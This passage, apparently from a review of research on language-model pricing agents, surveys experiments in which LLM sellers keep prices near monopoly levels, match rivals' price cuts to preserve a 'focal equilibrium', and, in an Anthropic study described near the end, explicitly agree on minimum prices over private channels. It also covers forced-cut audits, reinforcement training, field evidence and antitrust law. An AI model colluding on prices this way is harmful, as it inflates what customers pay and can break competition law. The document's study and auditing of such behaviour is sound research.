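Two LLM sellers can divide the profit in the same lopsided way. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-record seller with one that worked from summaries but could also see its rival's prices. In the last 100 periods, the raw-record seller always charged 0.36, a high price that Bichler and colleagues call an anchor. The other seller matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, winning every customer when it did. It therefore earned 66 percent of the profit, and the average price paid was 0.356, almost the monopoly level.

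When the second seller could not see the anchor's price, the anchor sometimes cut its price to win customers and then raised it back to the top. The average price paid fell to 0.26, but the second seller still took 71 percent of the profit. The roles can vary, though. In other single runs, each with two point-price sellers, one given a raw record and the other a summary, the seller with the summary took 86 percent of the profit when both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the seller with the raw record took 96 percent when both ran on GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning on.

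Different instructions can produce a similar split. In 21 runs, Fish and colleagues paired a GPT-4 seller given the profit prefix with one given the undercutting prefix. Both charged more than the Nash price and earned more than the Nash profit. The seller with the profit prefix charged more than its rival but earned less. It also charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its rival's instructions affected its price as well as its profit.

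Keppo and colleagues found that a difference in model size hardly changed the average price. A 32-billion-parameter seller and a 14-billion-parameter one settled at 1.78 on average, compared with 1.80 for two of the larger model, but they took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. They describe the larger model as a leader that sets the price and the smaller as a follower. In the run they examine in detail, however, the larger model ended up charging about 1.75 and the smaller about 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns 0.343 per period and the smaller 0.300, so by the end the smaller model was keeping its price high and the larger one was undercutting it.

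### Four providers' models in one market

Lee ran the most systematic test of mixed markets, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Four sellers competed in the standard logit market. Lee tested 11 compositions: the four single-model markets, the six pairings of two models with two sellers each, and a market with one seller of each model. Lee ran each composition 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

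The sellers used a shortened version of the profit prefix and saw the last 20 periods, including every rival's price. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level each provider allows. In the table, a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods. The third column averages the profit indices from the single-model markets of the models involved. A mixed market would have this average as its index if mixing had no effect.

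| Sellers | Profit index | Average of the single-model markets | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
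| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The choice of model mattered more in Lee's markets than the number of sellers did in those of Keppo and colleagues, whose price index ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 across markets of two to five sellers. Lee's single-model markets, all with four sellers, ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek to 1.78 for GPT, whose prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level.

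Adding Gemini sellers tended to raise profits, and Lee traces this to the first 30 periods. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for a while and then largely stopped, which left markets with Gemini sellers at higher prices. But the opening price can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, and still ended up much lower in their own market. They changed their prices in three quarters of the early periods and usually responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices.

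In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half its Nash profit. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the logit formula, a seller that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 16 times as much profit that period. These sellers had stopped looking for a better price, so no sensible threat of punishment is needed to explain why they kept one that earned them so little. The same inertia may have helped to hold prices steady in the more profitable Gemini markets.

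Markets with GPT sellers rarely settled, because these sellers kept moving towards their rivals' prices and their rivals responded. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

### Why the price leader earns less

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers more than Gemini sellers, and all three more than GPT sellers. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini again came third.

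Lee explains this with the theory of price leadership. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group of leading firms sets a high price and the remaining firms take that price as given. Each follower earns more than a leader because it can sell as much as it likes at that price, while the leaders have to sell less to keep the price up.

The logit market works in much the same way when followers charge slightly less than the leader. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller serves 20 percent of customers and earns 0.167, while each DeepSeek seller serves 25 percent and earns 0.197. The difference in profit is a quarter of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, close to the 0.28 that Lee measured.

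Leading can still be profitable if no other seller leads. The Gemini sellers in these markets had an average profit index of 0.59, well below the DeepSeek sellers' 0.87 but far above the 0.24 that sellers earned in a market with only DeepSeek sellers. The theory fits this division of profit well. It also fits the experiment by Fish and colleagues, where the seller with the higher price earned less.

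It is less clear that the Gemini sellers led for the reason the theory gives. A Gemini seller that cut its price from 1.85 to match the DeepSeek sellers at 1.79 would have raised its profit that period by about 12 percent. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their price following only 22 percent of new undercuts. They might have expected a cut to start a price war, but they might equally have stopped adjusting their prices, as the sellers stuck at 3.00 clearly had.

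### Whether diversity protects competition

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm, because sellers that can't interpret each other's signals will find it harder to collude. In their own experiments, prices fell when they paired an LLM seller with a Q-learner, or paired sellers with unequal patience or unequal access to data, but not when they paired models of different sizes.

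Mixing models from different providers has no consistent effect either. Across all of Lee's runs, the average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired models from different providers in their two-product market and, as Lee notes, found about as much collusion as between two copies of the same model.

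The mixtures behind these averages differed widely. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers raised the profit index from 0.24 to 0.73, and the mixture of Gemini and Claude was more profitable than a market of either model alone. A regulator that promoted diversity in those markets would have harmed customers. But replacing two Claude sellers with DeepSeek sellers lowered the index from 0.79 to 0.33. The individual estimates are uncertain, since most of the seven mixing effects are not statistically significant after Lee corrects for multiple testing. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the second ten.

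The best evidence that mixing models lowers prices is the market with one seller of each model. Its average price, 1.41, was the lowest of all 11 compositions, and half its runs ended near the Nash level. But it also contained a GPT seller, and GPT sellers unsettled nearly every market they were in. The three two-model combinations with GPT had an average profit index of 0.07, close to the 0.02 of the fully mixed market, while the three without GPT averaged 0.66. The fully mixed market's low profits could come from having four different models or from having GPT in particular. A market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers but no GPT seller would help to separate the two explanations, but Lee did not run one.

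## Testing whether a price cut would be punished

Tran and Yu trained the same small language model in two ways, then put each version in a market with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about 2.00 in nearly every period, slightly above the monopoly price of 1.925, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. The researchers then cut one seller's price by 10 percent for one period. The cut was profitable in one pair, where the rival kept charging 2.00, but lost money in the other, where the rival copied it in full.

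Only the second pair would have given a profit-seeking seller a reason not to undercut. The two pairs would look the same in a record of ordinary play, because no seller in either pair undercut the other unprompted. Evidence of punishment therefore has to come from something other than the price level. Fish and colleagues looked for it in their sellers' notes and small price movements, while Tran and Yu forced price cuts and observed the response.

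### Price wars in the sellers' notes

A plan that mentions a price war might propose starting one or avoiding one, so Fish and colleagues sorted the 239 sentences about price wars in their GPT-4 sellers' plans by meaning. They used a model that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They found that 221 of the sentences were closer to a set of phrases about avoiding a price war than to a set about starting one. About 60 percent of those 221 came from sellers with the profit prefix.

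These sentences are rare, fewer than three in every thousand, and might have no effect on prices. To test this, Fish and colleagues replaced the sellers' plans with three of them in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 markets. One of the three was advice to avoid drastic price drops because they could lead to a price war. The 3,024 new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. Fish and colleagues describe this increase as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, though dividing by the two-product markup of 0.925 gives 4 percent.

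The method also erases the seller's insights, and erasing them could have raised prices by itself. But when Fish and colleagues planted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. Both experiments erased the insights, so the 0.077 difference in price between them must come from the planted sentences.

This is good evidence that the notes influence prices, but weaker evidence that the prospect of retaliation does. All three price-war sentences also include advice against cutting the price. A model that simply follows this advice would charge more whether or not it predicts retaliation. Planting the same advice with a different reason, or with none, would distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also covers only the first 13 periods, whereas the high prices in question come from the last 50 of 300.

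Tran and Yu add the general objection that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what drives its actions. In their own experiments, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. These mentions appeared in up to 16 percent of replies for the open-weight models.

### Following the rival's last price

The second piece of evidence is a regression, which estimates how a seller's price depends on the two prices of the previous period:

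$$p_i^t = \alpha_i + \gamma\,p_i^{t-1} + \delta\,p_j^{t-1} + \varepsilon_i^t$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how closely the seller sticks to its own last price, and $\delta$ measures how closely it follows its rival's. Fish and colleagues used data from periods 101 to 300 of their main experiment.

| | Profit prefix | Undercutting prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price ($\gamma$) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price ($\delta$) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

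If the rival cut its price by 0.20 for one period, a seller with the profit prefix would charge about 0.02 less in the next period and about 0.01 less in the one after. With the undercutting prefix, the first reduction would be less than 0.005, and the estimate is only weakly significant. Fish and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, particularly because it is stronger with the profit prefix, which led to higher prices.

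However, short-sighted sellers also follow price cuts, even though they have no interest in punishing rivals. At prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, they cut their own price by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cuts. The GPT-4 sellers followed their rivals by only about a quarter of that.

Tran and Yu show how misleading the regression can be. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, almost the same prompt but told it that only the current period's profit counted. The model priced close to the Nash level, yet its coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

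Garra repeated the sentence sorting and the regression with DeepSeek-V3.1, but did not plant any sentences. The two sellers' average prices stayed close together, more so than with GPT-4, but many runs ended nearer the Nash price than the monopoly price. Sellers can evidently track each other's prices closely without keeping them high.

### Copying the market and forcing a cut

Tran and Yu measure the response to a price cut directly, adapting the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues had used on Q-learners. Their procedure, which they call an audit, has four main steps:

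1. Run a market for a while, then copy it, including each seller's price history and notes.
2. In the copy, lower one seller's price for one period, either by 10 percent or to the price that earns the most that period.
3. Let both markets continue, and compare the rival's price in the copy with its price in the undisturbed market.
4. Divide the difference by the size of the cut. A result of 0 means that the rival ignored the cut, and 1 means that it matched the cut in full.

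A language model's replies are partly random, so two copies of a market could diverge even without a price cut. To prevent this, both copies use the same random seeds to select the model's replies. When neither copy had a price cut, models running on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of cases. OpenAI's service follows seeds only approximately, and its models gave identical answers in 23 to 45 percent of cases. This adds noise to the results for OpenAI's models but doesn't bias them.

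In Tran and Yu's example, both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. The benchmark is the response of a rival that maximises only current profit. By the logit formula, that rival's best price is 1.618 against a seller charging 1.81 and 1.541 against one charging 1.63. The difference of 0.077 is 43 percent of the cut, so the benchmark response is 0.43.

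The next table shows how much the first seller gains from its cut under each response, assuming that this seller returns to 1.81 straight away, the rival returns one period later, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Rival's response | Rival's price in the next period | Total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cut) | 1.81 | +0.039 |
| 0.43 (benchmark) | 1.73 | −0.001 |
| 1 (matches the cut) | 1.63 | −0.054 |
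| 1.30 | 1.58 | −0.081 |

Matching the cut is enough to deter it, but it isn't punishment in the strict sense, because the rival gives up almost no profit by matching. With the first seller back at 1.81, the rival's most profitable price for that period is 1.62, and it charges 1.63. Tran and Yu use a looser standard, counting a response as enforcement if it exceeds the benchmark and the cut is unprofitable, whatever rule produced the response.

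They add three checks. They test sellers known to punish, to make sure the audit detects them. They test sellers told to consider only the current period, which have no reason to punish. Finally, they multiply the cost and all other money amounts in the market by ten. The Nash and monopoly prices then rise tenfold, so sellers that respond to the economics of the market should keep the same price index. The index would change for a seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost. At a cost of 1, it charges 1.50, slightly above the Nash price, for an index of 0.06. At a cost of 10, it charges 10.50, far below the Nash price of 14.73, for an index of −0.94.

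The audit's main weakness is that each forced cut lasts only one period, so a seller that punishes only repeated cuts would appear not to punish at all. The audit could also overstate deterrence, because a seller that deters a single cut may not deter every profitable strategy. In the Q-learner pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a one-period cut nearly always lost money, but the best possible departure from the learned strategy raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

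### Sellers that anchor on numbers

The audit did detect the sellers known to punish, including Tran and Yu's Q-learners, whose response was 1.30. Q-learners with a discount factor of zero showed no clear response. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a response of 1.72 when instructed to hold the monopoly price and charge the Nash price for one period after a cut. That cut cost the seller who made it about twice the Nash profit for one period.

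Without such instructions, the open-weight models behaved very differently. Tran and Yu ran six of them in the logit market with a neutral request for total profit, and ran Qwen3-8B again with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Model | Price index at a cost of 1 | Price index at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 |
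| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 |

Changing the currency unit moved six of the seven indices by more than chance would explain. Two Phi-4 sellers price like a successful cartel when the product costs $1 per item, but charge slightly less than the Nash price when it costs $10. The two markets are economically identical, so a threat of punishment can't explain the difference. The models seem to anchor on the cost figure and choose prices that look reasonable for it.

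The forced cuts support the same conclusion. Only Qwen3-32B followed the most profitable cut by more than the benchmark, with a response of 0.51. Its response was almost the same, 0.48, when it was instructed to maximise only current profit, so the response was probably not a way to protect future profits.

Anchoring also matters for interpreting the earlier LLM experiments. Fish and colleagues report averages across their three currency scales, and most other experiments used only one scale. A high average price found at a cost of 1 may not appear when the same market is expressed in different units.

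Tran and Yu also rebuilt Fish and colleagues' agent, with the same notes and prompt prefixes, and ran it on two gpt-oss models. With the profit prefix, both models priced near the Nash level, with indices of 0.13 and 0.15. Their responses to a 10 percent price cut were 0.23 and 0.42, at or below the benchmark of about 0.4 for a short-sighted seller. So the high prices that GPT-4 charged with this design don't appear with every model.

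The same weakness appeared in the simulated financial market that Tran and Yu also used for Q-learners. In that market, informed traders hide among others who trade at random. If the volume of random trading quadruples, the informed traders should place orders four times as large. Models without reasoning barely changed their orders. Two Qwen3-8B traders therefore had a collusion index of −5.10 in a thin market, which suggests extreme competition, and 1.37 in a deep one, which is above the cartel level. Only two of 140 tests on LLM traders without instructions to punish found a significant response, fewer than the three or so expected by chance.

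### GPT-5.2 matches price cuts

GPT-5.2 was the exception among the prompted sellers. Tran and Yu ran it with the profit prefix and high reasoning effort in eight sessions of 100 periods. After a 10 percent cut, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 per unit, compared with a benchmark of 0.37. The estimate stays well above the benchmark even if each session counts as a single observation.

This response did not reliably lead to high profits. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods of each session.

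| Session | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.18 | Still falling |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.15 | Low |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.61 | Stable above the monopoly price |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.47 | Cartel-like |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.18 | Low |
| 6 | 1.68 | 1.29 | One seller far above the other |
| 7 | 2.32 | 0.71 | Still falling |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.50 | Cartel-like |

Only sessions 4 and 8 settled at prices that a successful cartel might charge. The average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.41, so it may not have been above the competitive level.

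This is compatible with the GPT-5.2 replication by Fish and colleagues, where the average profit was clearly above the Nash profit, because their ratio of 1.22 is well inside the interval. The replication also had 21 runs instead of eight, and each was three times as long. GPT-5.2 opens with high prices and lowers them slowly, which helps to explain why the average price index was 1.23 in the shorter sessions and 0.70 in the longer ones. Sessions 3 and 7 also support the earlier explanation that the replication had a high average price but only a modest average profit because a few markets had prices far above the monopoly level.

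Tran and Yu rebuilt the final state of each of the two cartel-like sessions and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts almost exactly in both sessions. In session 4, the stated aim in one seller's plan was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Another GPT-5.2 plan included the instruction to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

In the most informative test, Tran and Yu restarted session 4 with the same prices and notes and changed only the goal, telling the sellers that only current profit counted. The response to a cut fell from a full match to 0.40, about what a short-sighted seller would do. The sellers' notes still contained the plan to match cuts, so the plan affected their prices only when future profit mattered. This is the clearest evidence so far that a prompted language model can respond to price cuts in order to protect later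 profits. The Q-learners' behaviour similarly depended on the discount factor.

The evidence is limited. The test with the changed goal covers one session and four cuts, and Tran and Yu chose the two cartel-like sessions after seeing their prices. The size of the loss is little evidence of punishment, because the cuts lost about as much with the short-sighted sellers as with the patient ones. High reasoning effort alone doesn't explain the matching, since gpt-oss-20b barely responded to cuts at the same setting. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its notes. GPT-5.2 was also the only commercial model in the pricing audit. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so nobody has yet shown whether the sellers in Fish and colleagues' original experiment would have punished a forced cut.

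### Training a language model on its profits

A firm could train a language model on the profits its prices earn, instead of only prompting it. Tran and Yu did this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The model plays several sessions in parallel, and each price gets credit for that period's profit and the discounted profits that follow. Training then raises the probability of prices that did better than the group's average. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in 16-period sessions with a discount factor of 0.9.

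The model learned different behavior depending on the rival it trained against. The next table shows test results for the model from the first training run against each rival. Each model was tested in a market with two copies of itself. Gains are in multiples of the Nash profit for one period.

| Rival in training | Price in the test | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
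| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost and ignore its rival. The price cut lost money only because the model's price of 1.50 was already close to the Nash price. When its cost was 10, the model still added only 0.50, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how to find the competitive price.

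The tit-for-tat rival always copied the model's last price. Undercutting this rival brought one good period followed by a worse one, so the model learned to keep its price high. But the rival never cut its price first, and the model never learned how to respond to a cut. Tran and Yu describe the model as having learned to be deterred from undercutting without learning how to deter a rival from it. Two copies of the model will both charge 2.00, although either could profit by undercutting.

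The cheater charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods. The model learned to copy each cut one period later. By then the cheater had often returned to the monopoly price, so the model undercut it and earned an immediate profit. Copying cuts also discourages cheating when the model competes against a copy of itself.

This enforcement was unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater nine times with different random seeds. Seven pairs held a price of about 2.00, but a 10 percent cut lost money in only four of them. In the other three, the sellers took turns charging the lower price, and the seller that had cut first came out ahead. Prices in the remaining two pairs fell to cost or below. With only nine runs, the true share of pairs that would punish a price cut could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

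Even where the cut lost money, the loss was small. Cutting from 2.00 to 1.80 gains 0.395 of a period's Nash profit, and if the rival fully matches the cut, the seller loses 0.434 in the next period. If the rival matched for just one period, the cut would lose money only at a discount factor above 0.91. Smaller cuts were generally profitable even when the rival matched them, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

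### The price war that training missed

Tran and Yu had programmed the cheater to stop cheating for ten periods if the model responded to a cut with a price at least 0.10 below both the Nash price and the reduced price. One such response cost the model 27 percent of a period's Nash profit, but a model that always responded this way would have earned 5 percent more over a session than one that matched the cuts.

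None of the language models learned by themselves to answer a price cut with a price war, because they hardly ever tried it. Each of the nine training runs included about 40,000 responses to a cut, and only 5 to 23 were price wars. Training would have rewarded a price war early in a session, since it would have earned about one period's Nash profit more than matching the cut. The models also varied their prices less as training went on. When every session in a group contains the same price, none does better than the average, so GRPO has no signal to train on. PPO, another training method, doesn't have this limitation, but models trained with it didn't learn to respond with a price war either.

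The models' habit of copying numbers from the prompt probably made matching easier to find, because the prompt includes the rival's last price but not the price needed for a price war. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, the untrained model opened at exactly 1.34 about half the time, and most of the trained versions did so almost always. However, they were not charging that price in response to a cut.

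Q-learners did find the price war, because their random exploration makes them try every price on their list. After three million periods against the same cheater, 49 of 50 used it regularly. After 100,000 to 300,000 periods, which is closer to the language models' experience, only one in 50 did. Q-learners limited to the price list from the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues only matched the cuts, because the lowest price on that list is too high to count as a price war here.

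To test whether lack of experience was the problem, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cut with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that price. The model then learned the strategy in all four training runs. It did not learn the strategy when it saw the same price wars but was not trained as if it had chosen them.

Even then, the model often did not apply what it had learned to new situations. In three of the four runs, two copies of the model settled at 2.00 and responded to a 10 percent cut only by matching it for one period, so the cut was profitable. The copies started price wars mainly in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. The fourth run was the only one in which every cut that Tran and Yu tested lost money.

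The Q-learning results are therefore a poor guide to whether a trained language model will punish price cuts. A Q-learner's exploration schedule forces it to try harsh responses, while a language model mostly tries prices to which it already assigns high probability. Tran and Yu trained only models with at most four billion parameters, for about 100,000 periods, so larger models might explore more widely. But size alone may not help, because among the untrained models they tested, those with up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often than the small ones.

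## Applying the results to real markets and the law

All the markets described so far are simulated. The sellers mostly stay the same, each usually offers one product, and customers see all the prices at once. To predict real prices from these results, we need some idea of how these simplifications affect prices and whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets.

### What the simulated markets leave out

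New competitors would usually push prices down. The European Commission (2026) notes in its guidelines on abuse of a dominant position that prices above the competitive level attract entry. Under the logit formula, if a third firm with the same cost and quality enters while two incumbents hold their monopoly price of 1.925, its most profitable price that period is about 1.59. It then earns 0.344, almost three times the 0.120 it would earn if all three firms charged the Nash price, and each incumbent's profit falls from 0.337 to 0.142. But an entrant running the same agent as the incumbents might keep its price high instead of undercutting them, since three copies of one DeepSeek model settled on the monopoly price.

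Prices rise when customers compare fewer offers, even without collusion. If half the customers in the two-firm market looked at only one seller each, split evenly between the two, the Nash price would rise from 1.473 to about 1.65. An observer who used 1.473 as the benchmark would then calculate a price index of 0.39 for two sellers competing normally. AI shopping agents could lower prices by comparing more offers than a person would, but they could also compare fewer. Companies told the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), that an agent that automatically reorders a product may never check for a cheaper alternative.

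Changing demand probably lowers prices among Q-learners, whose profit index fell from 85 to 70 percent under the largest random shocks. It could raise or lower prices among LLM sellers. Some models are slow to adjust when the best price changes, so they would charge too much when demand falls and too little when it rises.

Selling many products makes coordination much harder for Q-learners. With two products per seller, the standard table would grow from 3,375 entries to over 11 million. An LLM agent needs only a longer prompt, and LLM agents have divided two products between them. Even without colluding, a firm with several similar products would charge more for each, for the same reason that the monopoly price exceeds the Nash price.

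Human managers would probably correct the most extreme prices. Few would leave a price at 3.00 while earning less than half the Nash profit, as some of Lee's Gemini sellers did, or keep selling barely above cost, as some GPT-5-mini sellers did. In less extreme cases the effect is uncertain, because managers might lower the software's price to win customers or raise it to end a price war.

### Pricing software already in use

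The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because their managers already expect higher margins. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

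Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted, and found no change where only one did. In the logit market, a margin 28 percent above the Nash margin would mean a price of about 1.61 and a price index of 0.29. The comparison is rough, because the stations may not have been pricing competitively before adopting.

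Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors, although they should have if the software worked by estimating demand better. The software seems instead to have weakened competition between stations, but we can't tell how from higher margins alone. It might have learned to punish price cuts, or its designers might have programmed it to match rivals' prices quickly. The kind of Q-learning that Calvano and colleagues studied is an unlikely explanation, because it would need about a century of hourly prices.

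Evidence from other industries is less direct because, as the Kansas City Fed notes, firms do not publicly report whether they use AI to set prices. Economists have instead used job advertisements, counting a firm as an adopter if it advertises a job that requires AI skills and mentions pricing. The share of advertised pricing jobs that require AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010.

Adams, Fang and Liu (2024) found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and that adopters' sales, employment and markups grew faster. They explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its demand, so adopters' markups can rise without collusion. Adopters might also have grown faster without the software, since they were already more productive.

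Neither study isolates LLM agents. The German software predates commercial language models, and a job advertisement for AI pricing doesn't reveal what kind of AI the firm will use.

Firms' silence also makes it hard to know how many already let language models set their prices. In its July 2026 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence considered that AI agents still played too limited a role for algorithmic collusion, because they could not yet negotiate prices or act with real independence for a buyer. That argument mainly concerns agents that shop for customers. A merchant could ask a language model for tomorrow's price, as in the experiments, even if the model had neither ability.

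Companies are building the systems agents would need to trade. Google and OpenAI were testing and gradually introducing protocols that connect agents with online shops, and Mastercard launched a payment system for transactions between agents in June 2026. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, language-model agents haggled over real goods on behalf of people, who then met to exchange them. This was an experiment, but it shows that agents can already help set the price of a real sale.

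### Why high prices may be legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. A firm that independently keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same has made no such agreement.

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, discussed how antitrust law applies to software in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. When several competitors use the same pricing software, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The software is the hub, each firm's relationship with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. If the competitors have agreed to fix prices, the arrangement is illegal per se, meaning courts condemn it without a detailed market analysis, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Without an agreement among them, courts weigh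 the arrangement's benefits against its harms.

Courts have reached different conclusions about particular software. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a case against the software company Yardi to proceed, holding that the alleged conduct could be illegal per se. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

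The best-known civil case concerns RealPage, whose software combined data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. RealPage and the Justice Department settled in November 2025. RealPage can continue to sell pricing software, but it may use only rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rents for areas smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and adopt a compliance policy that the department approves.

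Glad extended the same reasoning to language models. In his example, two competitors feed confidential data into one model and follow the prices it recommends. If each understood that its data would influence the other's recommendations, that understanding could be the agreement. He said that most AI providers train their models on what users enter by default, so a model could become a hub for confidential information. He added that he was not announcing a theory for future charges.

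This reasoning probably would not apply to the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment, because they share no confidential data. If two real firms set up such sellers independently, their customers could pay far more than the competitive price without any agreement between the firms. Harrington argued in 2019 that Section 1 does not cover software that learns to collude without human involvement. He proposed that the law instead prohibit certain pricing algorithms, and that authorities test algorithms to identify the prohibited ones.

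European law has a rule that does not depend on an agreement. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination. The European Commission looks at whether the firms can:

- reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
- observe whether the others keep to it
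- deter each other from departing from it
- withstand pressure from competitors and customers.

The Commission expects algorithms to help with the first two, even when firms differ or the market is not very transparent. It adds that growing use of algorithms may therefore lead to more findings of collective dominance.

The Commission's standard for deterrence is looser than the economists' definition of punishment. A firm may be deterred from cutting its price if it knows that its rivals would respond with similar cuts and it would gain nothing. The Commission does not need to show that anyone has retaliated or threatened to. Two sellers that reliably match each other's price cuts could meet this standard, and a forced-deviation audit could provide evidence that they do.

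A finding of collective dominance would not by itself make the high prices illegal, because the firms must also have abused their position. The Commission's guidelines cover exclusionary abuses, meaning conduct that can shut out competitors. Two sellers that only charge high prices do not shut anyone out and may even attract competitors. Excessive prices can be a different kind of abuse, which these guidelines do not cover. The Commission also acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. The guidelines bind only the Commission, but the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority notes that they may guide national courts and authorities.

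The French authority does not propose a new law either. *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's summary of its opinion, recommends fully applying the existing rules and, if particular innovations need more, trying non-binding guidance first.

### Agents that can send messages

The legal position changes when agents can message each other, because they can then make an explicit agreement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each try to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

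If human managers had exchanged those messages, the agreement would be easy to recognise. When agents exchange them, a court must also decide whether the firms are responsible for the agreement. Glad thinks intent depends on what people knew when they chose to use and rely on the system. A firm that deployed an agent to fix prices could not blame the software, but the case is harder if nobody at the firm expected the agent to contact a rival.

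Anthropic also reports that the agents continued to collude after losing all direct communication channels, matching prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is weaker evidence, because competing sellers with identical costs would also charge similar prices. Matching prices suggest collusion only if they are well above the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no competitive price for comparison.

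### Fitting the remedy to the cause

Glad praised the RealPage settlement for targeting the source of the harm, the sharing of confidential data, without banning pricing software. The same principle would lead to different remedies for LLM sellers, depending on why their prices are high.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would respond to a price cut | A forced cut loses money because of the response, and the response weakens when future profit no longer counts | Delay or restrict automatic responses to rivals' prices |
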